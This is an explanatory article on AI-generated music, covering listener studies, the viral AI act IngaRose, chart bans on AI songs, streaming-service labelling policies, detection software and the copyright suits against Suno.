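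Even so, only 3% passed, a quarter of the rate expected from tossing a coin, so people's mistakes must have leaned in one direction. They may assume that music is human unless something sounds wrong. Someone who heard no difference but called each track human 80% of the time would pass about 3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8).

The result also depends heavily on how the three clips happened to sound, however many people heard them. All three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

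### How do people do in controlled tests?

The test closest to IngaRose's case, in *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), used songs that ordinary Suno users had made and posted on Reddit. It paired these with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Every pair contained exactly one AI song, but people could answer that the first was AI, the second, both or neither, or that they couldn't tell. The analysis covers 308 people, who judged four pairs each.

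When people picked one of the two songs, guessing would have made them right 50% of the time. They were right 60% of the time overall:

- **Random pairs:** 53%, too close to 50% to rule out guessing.
- **Similar pairs:** 66%.
- **Similar pairs with lyrics:** 75%.

Similar pairs were probably easier because fewer other differences got in the way.

But people picked a single song in only 57% of their answers. If the other answers count as mistakes, accuracy falls from 60% to 34%. A survey that required three correct answers in a row would then pass only about 4% of these listeners, assuming the answers were independent:

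0.34 × 0.34 × 0.34 ≈ 3.9%

The result could be reported as 96% of participants failing, almost the same as Deezer's figure, but participants did better than chance when they chose one song.

With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those with less than a year's practice. They were 2.4 times as high for people who already knew about AI music services as for those who didn't. Listeners who answered correctly were more likely to mention the voice, the sound or technical details in their comments.

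Musical training seems to help less when listeners hear a bare melody, without the breathing or metallic consonants that can give AI vocals away in a full recording. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 short melodies to 71 musically trained people, who judged whether each came from a person, AI or a collaboration between the two. Their answers were only very weakly linked to the melodies' true origins, at about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming everyone judged every melody.

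People can also be consistently wrong. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 80.4% of listeners who saw no labels thought a calm human piece was AI-composed, and 76.5% thought its AI counterpart was human-composed. They did much better with upbeat music. Of those who preferred the calm AI piece, 94.1% believed that a person had composed it. That belief may have influenced their preference, or the other way around.

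"Celebrate Me" was probably harder to identify as AI-generated than the songs in these tests. Someone who hears a few seconds of it behind a TikTok video has no second song to compare it with. The newest Suno songs in the Reddit collection date from February 2025, over a year before "Celebrate Me", and the software has improved since. Listeners quickly doubted the voice on "Rubberz", but they already knew how Fenix Flexin sounded, whereas nobody had heard IngaRose sing before the Suno songs.

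AI-generated music may also be harder to identify in soul than in most other genres. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), Stammer, Strauss and Knees asked people to rate AI instrumentals from 1 (definitely AI) to 6 (definitely human). Soul averaged 3.60, one of the highest scores, and dubstep averaged 2.54, the lowest. The differences between genres were statistically significant only among tracks made with Suno.

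### Does an "AI" label lower people's opinion?

To test this, researchers play everyone the same music and change only what they say about its origin. Stammer and colleagues did so with 178 people and 76 instrumentals made with the AI generators Suno and Stable Audio. They told one group that AI had composed the music, a second that it came from film soundtracks, and a third that it was a mixture of human and AI work.

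Music described as a soundtrack scored 0.30 points higher on a five-point liking scale than the same music described as AI. People liked Suno's tracks 0.59 points more than Stable Audio's, so the choice of generator mattered about twice as much as the label. When the researchers allowed for personality, musical taste and attitudes to AI, the label's effect shrank to 0.21 points and was no longer statistically significant.

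The third group liked the music no more than the group who believed it was all AI, so suspecting that music is AI-generated may reduce listeners' enjoyment as much as being certain of it. But the word "soundtrack" could also have raised expectations, in which case the AI label explains only part of the gap.

Songs with a singer are closer to IngaRose's music. In Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' *Moral echoes* (2026), 400 people in the United States and Britain heard three songs and read descriptions of the human musician or AI model said to have made them. People had actually written and sung all the songs, and the researchers had replaced the voices with cloned ones. When the description was neutral, the AI label lowered liking by about 4 points out of 100. That could be chance, since the likely range was from a 10-point drop to a 2-point rise. Reading that a human musician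 had abused people lowered liking by about 8 points.

The lyrics in that experiment were in Norwegian, which the listeners could not understand. An AI label might matter more for "Celebrate Me", because its lyrics describe hardship that listeners may want to believe someone lived through.

In *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) asked 300 people whether they had imagined a story while listening to short piano pieces, and how engaging the story was. People imagined stories less often, and found them less engaging, when the music was labelled "AI". Who had actually composed it made no significant difference.

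| Experiment | Measure | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stammer and colleagues | Liking, 1 to 5 | 3.18 ("soundtracks") | 2.88 |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | Liking, 0 to 100 | 64.8 | 60.7 |
| Wu and Holmes | Imagined a story | 57% | 50% |
| Wu and Holmes | Engagement with the story, 1 to 6 | 3.42 | 3.23 |

The label lowers average ratings by roughly 4% to 8% of the range on each of the three scales. A drop of that size wouldn't take most people from loving a song to hating it, though an average can hide a minority who react strongly.

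Other experiments have had mixed results on whether listeners rate music lower when they believe AI is involved. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, review 18 listener studies. In one, 120 people gave identical piano recordings lower marks when they thought a machine was playing. In another, 64 people heard AI-generated pop songs with randomly assigned labels, and the songs labelled AI scored higher for positive emotion. The second group were university students in Singapore, according to PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music*, so other listeners may react differently.

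Genre could explain some of the disagreement. In experiments described by He and Sun, the label hurt the reception of classical music but made little difference to electronic music, which people already associate with machines. But Stammer and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect varied across 15 subgenres, including soul. They had only about five tracks in each, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

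### Does it change what people play or buy?

Deezer reported that 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, and 45% would like to filter such songs out. Yet 66% said they would listen to one at least once, out of curiosity. Since 40% and 66% add up to more than 100%, some people must have given both answers, which suggests that the survey is better evidence of how people feel about AI music than of what they would do.

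Listeners' resistance to AI music tends to weaken once they hear it. Andrew Edelblum, a marketing researcher, and Joshua Poe studied this in *Liking Without Endorsing*. In principle, 88% of people preferred human-made music, but within 60 seconds of listening they rated a song just as highly with an AI label as with a human one, according to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026). They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the song with the AI label, for example by replaying or sharing it. Bette Midler fit this pattern when she posted about "Celebrate Me", praising the song but condemning how it was made.

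Of the available research, a German study, *When Music is Made by AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026), comes closest to testing an actual purchase. The researchers played human and AI songs to 1,248 regular listeners of pop and electronic dance music, and told only some of them which was which. Listeners who were not told slightly preferred the AI songs and would pay as much for them as for the human ones. Those who were told were less keen to hear an AI song again and would pay less for it. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), by the same researchers, adds that the effect came mainly from pop listeners. An AI label beside the iTunes buy button might therefore have reduced sales of "Celebrate Me".

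However, people don't always spend what they say they would. In a study by Abel and Johnson, readers rated a short story lower when it had an AI label, but they gave up just as much money and working time to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40% said they would have paid less for the same story if AI had written it. Songs may be different, but a 99-cent download is also a small purchase that people can make on impulse.

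Streaming data does not settle the question either. In November 2025, fully AI-generated tracks made up 34% of Deezer's daily uploads but only about 0.5% of its streams, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. The low share of streams is not clear evidence that the public rejects AI music, because Deezer keeps such tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its users rarely come across them. Most of the tracks may also be filler that would find few listeners whether or not it was labeled as AI.

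*Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, claims that people in Deezer's survey became much less willing to engage with a track once they learned it was AI-generated. Deezer's announcement reports only what people said they would do and mentions no before-and-after test.

Older listeners may be less likely to recognize AI music but no more or less likely to mind it, though the evidence is limited and no study has tested both in the same people. In the test by Figueiredo and colleagues, the odds of a correct answer fell by about 3% with each year of age. At that rate, a 60-year-old would have roughly 60% lower odds than a 30-year-old with the same background, but this is only a rough guide for older people because half the participants were 27 or younger. Stammer and colleagues found no link between age and how much people liked AI music.

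### Did the fans of IngaRose and Eddie Dalton know?

Many people who bought "Celebrate Me" may never have seen the mention of Suno on IngaRose's Instagram profile. No survey of the song's buyers seems to exist, so it is unclear how many knew it was AI-generated.

Even a notice on the video does not reach everyone. The fact-checking site PolitiFact examined 24 YouTube videos that presented AI songs as famous singers' tributes to the murdered activist Charlie Kirk. Nearly all carried a notice about altered or synthetic content, but many commenters still believed the songs were real. One wrote "Thank you, Justin", apparently to Justin Bieber. Unlike IngaRose, these videos used real stars' names and fake pictures of them crying. The comments also don't show what share of viewers were fooled, because people who noticed the label may have said nothing.

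Eddie Dalton has attracted stronger accusations of deception. Nautilus' *AI Music vs. My Parents* describes Dalton's songs as designed to reach "as many unwitting listeners as possible". The writer's parents love "Another Day Old" and send it to their friends. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a song can spread without its AI label, since someone who receives it from a friend has little reason to check who made it.

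In answer to such charges, Dallas Little told Friedman that he puts an AI label on every video. Spotify credits Little as composer and producer, according to Complete Music Update's *Eddie Dalton's actually quite modest chart success sparks further debate*. But a songwriting credit does not show that the singer is artificial, since plenty of human singers perform other people's songs. Even if Little does label every video, many fans could still think Dalton is a real man.

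### Why could nobody settle the case of Sienna Rose?

Sienna Rose is a soul and jazz singer who may not be a real person. In January 2026, three of her songs were in Spotify's Viral Top 50, and one of them, "Into the Blue", had more than five million plays. She had released 45 tracks between 28 September and 5 December, about two every three days, according to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026). That pace made people suspicious, although a singer with a large backlog could match it.

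Deezer's software supported the suspicion. FBC News' *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (2026) reports that the company told the BBC it had flagged "many of her albums and songs" as computer-generated. TechRadar's *We think it's vitally important to be transparent with listeners* goes further, citing Deezer as saying that her music is completely AI-generated.

Her social media accounts suggested that she was real. They included videos of her lip-syncing to the songs, supposed childhood photographs and a clip in which she answered doubters with "I feel real", according to iMusician's *Sienna Rose and AI artists in music*. The clip later disappeared from her Instagram account. AI can generate videos and photographs as well as music, so none of this proved that she existed.

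People arguing about Sienna Rose also confused the question of whether software made the recordings with the question of whether a woman by that name wrote the words or appears in the videos. A detector can help answer only the first question. The poet Telisha Jones, for example, is a real person, but the voice of her act Xania Monet is artificial. Deezer's finding is good evidence that Rose's recordings are AI-generated. A live performance or a checkable history would be better evidence about the person, but neither seems to have emerged.

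Her monthly Spotify audience fell 88% after the controversy, from 3.6 million listeners in January (TechRadar) to about 438,000 in September (RouteNote, 2026). Some people may have left because they felt deceived, but viral acts often fade this fast anyway. IngaRose's monthly audience, by contrast, grew between April and August, after news reports worldwide had called the singer AI-generated.

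## How do charts and music services treat AI songs?

Apple does not seem to have removed "Celebrate Me", labelled it or commented on it publicly. IngaRose songs were still in the iTunes top 100 after "Celebrate Me" lost first place, and in November another song reportedly made with Suno, "Tell Me, How Is Heaven?", reached number one. Since April, Australia has barred AI-generated songs from its official charts, and more than 20 other countries may follow Australia. Spotify has also announced that it will not recommend AI personas by default. Billboard and the UK's Official Charts Company have no known ban on AI songs.

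### Would a buyer on iTunes have seen an AI label?

Apple showed customers no AI labels in April. It had introduced "Transparency Tags" on 4 March, some weeks before the song came out, but these appeared only in the data that record labels and distributors send to Apple. The tags were optional at first, and if a supplier left them out, Apple assumed the song contained no AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. Bandcamp, Spotify and Deezer had already acted on AI music by then, according to Engadget's *Apple Music can now flag AI content*.

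There are four tags, and a supplier can use several for the same release:

| Tag | What it covers | Would "Celebrate Me" need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Track | A "material portion" of the sound recording | Almost certainly, for the voice |
| Composition | Lyrics or other parts of the composition | Only if Suno wrote the words or tune |
| Artwork | Still or moving cover art | Only if AI made much of the cover |
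| Music Video | Any video that comes with the music | Only if AI made much of a video |

On 20 August Apple told suppliers that the tags were now compulsory and that listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in 2026. The requirement covers songs "primarily derived from a generative AI service", such as Suno. RouteNote reports that Apple has not said what percentage counts as a material portion.

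Alston (2026) writes in *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* that tagged music, compositions, artwork and videos will all display "Made With AI". Unless Apple adds more detail, a singer who used AI only for an album cover could get the same label as IngaRose.

It is also unclear what happens to a supplier who makes a false declaration. Apple leaves labels and distributors to decide what counts as AI-generated, as it does with genres and credits. In March the system had no visible enforcement, and PPC Land's *Apple Music's new AI tags put the honesty burden on labels* (2026) called the consequences of not declaring AI an unresolved question. Apple could check declarations with its own technology for identifying AI-generated tracks, but RouteNote's account of the August rules mentions no penalty.

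The tags probably apply to songs in the iTunes Store too. The December 2024 version of Apple's style guide for suppliers sets one standard for Apple Music and iTunes, which suggests that a song reaches both with the same data. But Apple has promised a visible label only for Apple Music, so people who buy an AI-generated song from iTunes may get no more warning than buyers of "Celebrate Me" did in April.

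The same guide allows Apple to hide songs that mislead customers by mimicking popular ones, or that use names and images similar to a famous artist's. IngaRose's name is invented and the songs are apparently original, so Apple had no obvious reason to act under this rule.

### Why did Sweden bar Jacub's song?

Three months before "Celebrate Me" topped iTunes, Sweden's chart body had to decide how to treat a much bigger streaming hit, "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I Know, You're Not Mine"). The folk-pop song, credited to a singer called Jacub who turned out to be AI-generated, led Spotify's chart in Sweden. By the time of the dispute, it had more than six million Spotify streams and Jacub had over 900,000 monthly listeners, according to Far Out's *Sweden bans viral AI-generated song from charts*. IngaRose had about as many monthly listeners in April, but no one has reported that the act topped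 a national streaming chart.

The journalist Emanuel Karlsten looked into who Jacub was and found that a Danish music publisher, Stella, had registered the song. Two of the credited rights holders worked in Stella's AI department. Karlsten saw the release as an "experiment" in how people respond to artificial artists, according to RouteNote's *Sweden disqualifies partly AI-generated folk-pop song from official charts despite Spotify success*.

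IFPI Sweden, the record industry body that compiles the official chart, Sverigetopplistan, then excluded the song, as *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden’s official charts* (Milmo, 2026) reported on 16 January. Ludwig Werner, the head of IFPI Sweden, said that a "mainly AI-generated" song does "not have the right to be on the top list" (Simpson, *It does not have the right to be on the top list*).

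The people behind Jacub replied that human songwriters and producers had made the song through a "focused, conscious and human-driven creative process". This may well be true even if software produced the voice. In an opinion piece for Hypebot, *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), Steve Canfield notes that the team defended the writing but not the vocal, and that chart compilers have no way to check such a claim.

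The word "mainly" allowed this argument. If writing, singing and production all count, a song with human writers and an AI singer could be judged either way. IngaRose's makers could make the same argument, since the act's profiles also say a person wrote the lyrics.

### Which charts exclude AI songs now?

On 10 July, a group of music organisations announced two voluntary labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", which depend mostly on whether a person or AI performed the music. A recording counts as AI-Generated if the lead vocal or a key instrument is performed by AI. ARIA, the Australian Recording Industry Association, uses the same definitions.

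By this test, "Celebrate Me" is AI-Generated unless a human singer comes forward, no matter who wrote its lyrics. Jacub's team could no longer rely on its songwriters' involvement either if a model produced the lead vocal.

On 29 July eleven music companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, proposed rules for the charts. The next day IFPI (2026), which represents the recording industry worldwide, began to apply them. Chart compilers must leave out a recording made with generative AI if they have "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions:

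- People made a substantial part of it ("substantially human made").
- The AI service was authorised and lawful.
- There are no concerns about manipulation.
- The recording complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
- Its release does not break the AI service's own terms.
- Streaming services tell listeners about the AI, where the law or an industry standard requires it.

The condition about authorised services could exclude many songs even if people did most of the work. Only a small minority of AI music tools have full licences from the industry, according to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026). To enforce the condition, a chart compiler would need to know which tools the artist used, and perhaps which versions. For example, Warner and BMG helped train Suno's v6 models, but "Celebrate Me" predates them. Both companies backed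 the chart rules, which would give licensed services an advantage over unlicensed competitors.

IFPI immediately applied the principles to charts it runs in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It is working with national groups on more than 20 other charts, including those of Sweden, France and New Zealand. "Celebrate Me" topped iTunes in five countries. IFPI's list does not include the official charts of three of them (the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada).

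In Australia, ARIA (2026) applied the rules on AI songs from the chart dated 31 August. It can remove a song retrospectively, withdraw its gold or platinum certification and ask for a number one award back. Artists can appeal and submit evidence of human work. ARIA's announcement lists only human authorship and the absence of manipulation as conditions, but PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reports that the AI services used must also be legal.

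Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer", which has AI vocals and drums, would probably be ineligible for the Australian charts now. Exclusion would have made little difference to the song, because it never rose above 67th on the singles chart. Its success came from radio, which ARIA does not control. ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, has asked radio stations to adopt similar rules.

The main charts differ as follows:

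| Chart | Position on AI songs | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Billboard, U.S. | No known ban | "Rubberz" reached 58 on the Hot 100 |
| Official Charts, UK | No known AI rule | Eddie Dalton came second on the sales chart |
| Sverigetopplistan, Sweden | Excludes "mainly AI-generated" songs | IFPI Sweden barred Jacub |
| Melon, South Korea | Allows them in practice | MEOMURU was number one for three days |
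| Circle Chart, South Korea | IFPI is working to apply its principles | No known test case |
| ARIA Charts, Australia | Excludes AI-generated songs | "Like a Prayer" would probably be ineligible |

Billboard has let AI songs chart based on listeners' response, Simpson writes. In August Luminate, which supplies Billboard's data, announced that its CONNECT platform could identify AI-generated songs and artists, with labels for customers due later in 2026. It had found thousands of AI-generated songs and artists, according to RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026). Billboard also uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks on its charts, Hypebot reports. These tools may make it easier for Billboard to exclude AI songs or rank them separately, but RouteNote stresses that Luminate's announcement was not a Billboard ban.

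The best-known British case, over takedown notices against "I Run" by HAVEN., was about copyright. The Music quotes a statement, reportedly from the Official Charts Company, that the company's policy excludes "any repertoire which is believed to potentially be infringing". Billboard withheld the song for similar reasons, and Complex quotes Billboard as saying it "reserves the right to withhold or remove titles". A later version with a human singer, Kaitlin Aragon, reached the British top ten.

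A September 2025 version of the Official Charts Company's *Chart Rules* page covers release formats and genres but not AI. Early in 2026, Simpson wrote that the company had not yet needed to take a definite position on AI. Dalton spent about two months on the sales chart that spring, which suggests that AI vocals alone did not disqualify a song.

South Korea may soon have one chart that ranks AI songs and another that excludes them. Melon ranks what its own customers play and download, and in November it let an AI-generated ballad stay at number one. Circle Chart, the Korean chart on IFPI's list, could exclude the same song, whose AI vocals would fail the test that Australia uses. The Korea Daily reports that the country's main copyright society tried to write criteria for recognising human work in AI-assisted songs, but withdrew the plan after a public debate.

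### What do streaming services and shops do?

Music services' policies affect millions of tracks, while chart rules affect only the few songs popular enough to chart. The services disagree about whether to judge the music, its makers' conduct or the artist's identity.

| Service | Accepts AI-generated songs? | What it does about them |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Music | Yes | Requires suppliers to declare AI; promises visible labels |
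| Deezer | Yes | Finds and labels them itself; does not recommend them |
| Spotify | Yes | Acts on spam and impersonation; limits recommendations of AI personas |
| Bandcamp | No | Bans music made wholly or largely with AI |

Deezer, a French streaming service, has labelled AI-generated songs since June 2025. It also keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, as Far Out's *Almost 50 per cent of songs being uploaded to Deezer are now* explains. Deezer finds the songs with its own software, whereas Apple's labels depend on suppliers' honesty.

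Spotify took a different view. A spokesperson told Complete Music Update in April that the company wanted to focus on harmful conduct, such as impersonation and spam, rather than judge songs by the tools used to make them. The spokesperson said AI use ranges from a producer mastering a track with it to a fully synthetic song. At the time, Spotify treated Dalton's songs like any others. It had also begun testing a tool that lets artists approve songs before they appear on their profiles, which helps against impostors but not against invented singers.

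By August, Spotify had changed its position, announcing that it would exclude music by "AI Persona" artists from editorial and algorithmic recommendations by default, according to *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. RouteNote describes an upcoming badge for profiles representing photorealistic AI-generated identities.

IngaRose would probably qualify because the act has no known human singer and many AI-generated pictures. But the policy depends on the identity in the profile, so it could miss a human performer who releases songs with a generated voice. Fenix Flexin is a real rapper, so "Rubberz" would presumably not get the badge even if all its vocals were AI-generated. Someone who generated songs with Suno could also use a drawing instead of photorealistic pictures.

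Bandcamp, where musicians sell downloads and records directly to fans, has the strictest policy of the four. A ban there would have had little effect on "Celebrate Me", whose buyers came through TikTok and iTunes.

### How much of the new music is AI-generated?

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. In April 2026 it received almost 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44% of its new music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. It was receiving about 10,000 a day when it launched its detector in January 2025. mxdwn reports that the share has since passed 50%, but RouteNote says this happens "on peak days", so the share may be slightly lower on an ordinary day.

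In April, the 75,000 AI tracks were 44% of the music Deezer received, so the total was about 170,000 tracks, of which about 95,000 were other music.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | about 50% | 90,000 |

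Uploads of other music hardly changed over this period, so AI tracks account for all of the growth. They do not seem to have replaced much human music so far. The figures are rounded, and the last column presumably includes some AI-assisted or undetected AI tracks.

Apple reports a lower share of AI uploads than Deezer. Its head of music, Oliver Schusser, said in August that wholly AI-generated tracks made up more than a third of monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening. On Deezer they account for 1–3% of streams. The two companies use different detectors and may receive different music, so both upload figures could be right.

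### How does detection software work?

A detector checks a recording for traces that a song generator leaves in the sound. As the third section explained, a generator's decoder expands a short code into millions of numbers. Because it does this in regular steps, it can leave faint patterns, evenly spaced in frequency, that people do not notice but software can measure. Developers train a detector on many recordings they know to be AI-generated or human-made until it can tell them apart.

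The Decoder's *The flood of AI music is reshaping how streaming platforms handle new* reports that Deezer has used a patented detection system since January 2025 and plans to license it more widely. Deezer says it can identify "100% AI-generated music" from Suno, Udio and other generators. The 100% refers to songs made entirely by AI, not to the system's accuracy. Treblo makes a more specific claim, an error rate of less than one in 10,000, but neither company's statement is an independent test.

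Even a low error rate matters when a service checks so much music. If Deezer receives 95,000 other tracks a day, the number of mistakes would be:

95,000 × 0.01% ≈ 10 a day

95,000 × 1% = 950 a day

For charts, the share of flags that are wrong matters more. Suppose a chart of 100 songs includes one AI-generated song. A detector that always caught it but also flagged 1% of human songs would flag about one human song on average, so about half of its flags would be wrong. A chart compiler would need other evidence, such as project files, before excluding a song. Australia's appeals process gives artists a chance to provide that evidence.

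Changing a song's pitch or speed, adding noise or compressing the file can weaken the patterns that detectors look for, although developers can train detectors on altered songs too. New generators may leave different patterns, so detectors need regular updates. The effect of an edit depends on the detector, so a single accuracy figure can't cover every edit and detector.

A detector that gives one result for a whole song may misclassify a recording that mixes human and AI parts, such as a human vocal over a Suno backing track. The industry's labels depend on which part is AI-generated. Australia, for example, accepts AI backing vocals but not AI lead vocals. A chart compiler could use software to separate the parts and test each one, but the separation can alter the sound.

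Canfield says no test can tell whether a person or a model wrote a chord progression or a verse. If a singer accepted IngaRose's invitation and recorded "Celebrate Me" with a band, the recording would contain nothing for a detector to flag, even if Suno had composed the whole tune. The new version would probably count as human-made under the July labels, because ARIA confirms that they do not cover lyrics or composition. Apple's Composition tag does cover them, but Apple relies on the supplier to disclose the use of AI.

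### Should AI songs be excluded, labelled or treated like any others?

Supporters of exclusion see a chart as a kind of award. IFPI's chief executive, Victoria Oakley, says that charts "do more than just track sales; they celebrate human artistry and endeavour". Herd adds that rewarding unlicensed AI music would undermine the recordings used to train the software. Herd's argument does not apply to licensed AI music, so the rules need a separate condition about human work.

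That condition is the hardest part of the policy to apply, because "substantially human made" seems to cover the whole song and a compiler can check little beyond the recording. A Suno song could be excluded even if its lyricist spent months on it, while a singer's recording of ChatGPT's lyrics would stay on the chart. A chart that leaves out popular songs is also a less complete and accurate record of what people play, although Herd promises that Australia's will remain "a transparent measurement of the music Australia consumes".

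Record companies also have a commercial interest, because AI songs compete with their artists. The companies' trade groups own or have links with many chart compilers, according to Complete Music Update. These interests are a reason to look closely at which AI songs the companies object to, though they don't make the companies' argument wrong.

Labelling is a milder policy that leaves the choice to listeners, and a wrong label is easier to correct than a lost week on the chart. Many people would use the information. In a July study by Luminate that Hypebot cites, 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested. But labels that rely on musicians' own declarations are least reliable for those who most want to hide their use of AI. Since an AI label can reduce what listeners would pay, honest musicians may lose sales to dishonest ones unless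 services check the declarations.

The case for equal treatment is that listeners can judge a song for themselves, whatever tools its makers used. Spotify is right that AI use falls on a spectrum, and the other two policies both have to draw a line somewhere on it. Equal treatment avoids drawing that line, but it leaves listeners uninformed and gives mass-produced tracks the same access to recommendations as everything else. Much of the listening to AI music on Deezer is fraudulent, so a service that ignores how music was made loses a useful warning sign of fraud. Spotify's move on AI personas suggests that it no longer thinks acting against spam and impersonation is enough.

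The clearest problem with a song like "Celebrate Me" is that people could buy it without learning that the singer was artificial. A visible label in the iTunes Store would address this, and Apple could add one without deciding whether Ingrid's lyrics make the song human enough. A chart that celebrates performers could reasonably go further and exclude the song, but the iTunes chart only ranks what people buy.

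## Does a hit like this take anything from human musicians?

Bette Midler liked "Celebrate Me", but in August 2026 she wrote on Instagram that the machine behind it had stolen from thousands of artists, who received "zero compensation". The singer and actor Tyrese Gibson defended the song in the comments. He wrote that he knew it was AI, but that many people are depressed, divorced or discouraged, and it had inspired even him. FBC News also quotes him asking which human writer and singer was going to make a better song.

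Gibson did not really answer Midler, because a song can give people hope even if Suno built its software on work it never paid for. Midler's complaint contains three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that Suno used recordings without permission, that the voice imitates real singers, and that musicians lose money. Suno admits copying recordings from YouTube, but the courts have not yet decided whether this broke U.S. law. Nobody has produced evidence that the voice copies one particular singer's. "Celebrate Me" itself can't have cost other musicians much, though AI music as a whole could cost them much more if its audience grows.

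### Did Suno copy musicians' recordings?

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in June 2024, accusing it of copying their recordings to train its models. Suno replied that building the service had required "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably included" theirs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*. Suno has since admitted taking audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno denies this was unlawful.

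Midler's figure of "thousands" of artists is probably too low. Even if each artist had made 500 of the recordings, 20 million recordings would come from 40,000 artists. The admissions almost certainly apply to the software behind "Celebrate Me" too. The song came out in March, and Suno released v6, which it says it trained on different data, in September.

The record companies first named 560 recordings as examples, because Suno would not say what it had used. Once they had access to the training data, they searched it with Audible Magic, a service that recognises recordings from their sound. They then asked to add 61,026 recordings to the case, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused in August but suggested filing a separate case. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, some from before 1972, as PayAuthors' *Universal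 and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) explains.

The number of recordings matters because U.S. law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work if the copying was wilful:

560 × $150,000 = $84 million

60,202 × $150,000 ≈ $9.03 billion

The second figure is more than the $5.4 billion valuation investors gave Suno this year, but it is a maximum. At the usual legal minimum of $750 a work, damages in the second suit would be about $45 million.

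Several other rights holders are also suing:

| Who sued Suno | When | Main complaint | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony, first U.S. suit | June 2024 | Copying 560 recordings; bypassing YouTube's protection | Motions to decide the case without a trial due by 22 June 2027 |
| GEMA, Germany | January 2025 | Use of well-known songs | Suno lost in Munich on 31 July 2026 |
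| Koda, Denmark | November 2025 | Copyright | No judgment reported |
| Round Hill Music, U.S. | August 2026 | Copyright; damages could pass $1 billion | The publisher says it won't settle |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists, U.S. | September 2026 | Use of names and likenesses | Proposed class action |
| SOCAN, Canada | September 2026 | Copyright | No judgment reported |
| Universal and Sony, second U.S. suit | September 2026 | Copying 60,202 recordings; bypassing YouTube's protection | Suno has asked the court to pause it |

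Owners of rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem filed more lawsuits in November, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026).

Suno wants Saylor to pause Universal and Sony's second suit until he rules on fair use in the first. The timetable in PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) makes that ruling unlikely before mid-2027.

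### Is training like a person listening to music?

Suno's main defence is fair use, the U.S. rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. As Weatherbed reported in August 2024, Suno and its rival Udio admitted training on copyrighted material and argued that this was fair use. Suno compared its models to a child who listens to a lot of rock and then writes rock songs, and said that learning does not infringe copyright.

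The comparison has some force, since musicians do learn by listening and no one expects them to pay everyone who influenced them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that fair use protects learning by machines as well as people (EFF). A song generator writes a new code for each song, as described earlier, rather than pasting together clips from a library.

But a child can learn from the radio without downloading millions of files, and copyright law restricts copying but not listening. The scale is different too. Someone who has listened to soul music all their life can write only so many songs, while Suno has more than two million paying subscribers who can each generate songs in minutes.

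Two California judges disagreed in 2025 about whether competition from AI is like competition from people. PYMNTS reports that William Alsup likened worries about AI competition to complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates rivals. Vince Chhabria feared that AI could flood the market and weaken people's incentive to create. Chhabria's concern seems closer to the musicians' complaint, because they have always competed with people who learned from their records, but not with a product that turns those records into millions of new songs.

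### What have U.S. courts decided about training?

The rulings so far point in different directions, and none of them is about a music generator.

| Case | Result | How it could affect Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use; keeping pirated copies was not | Supports training, but the YouTube downloads could be a problem |
| Authors v. Meta, June 2025 | Fair use, because the authors had too little evidence of harm | Invites record companies to bring better evidence |
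| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 2026 | Not fair use | Counts against training a product that competes with its source |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Argued on 21 October 2026, with no ruling that day | Concerns song lyrics |

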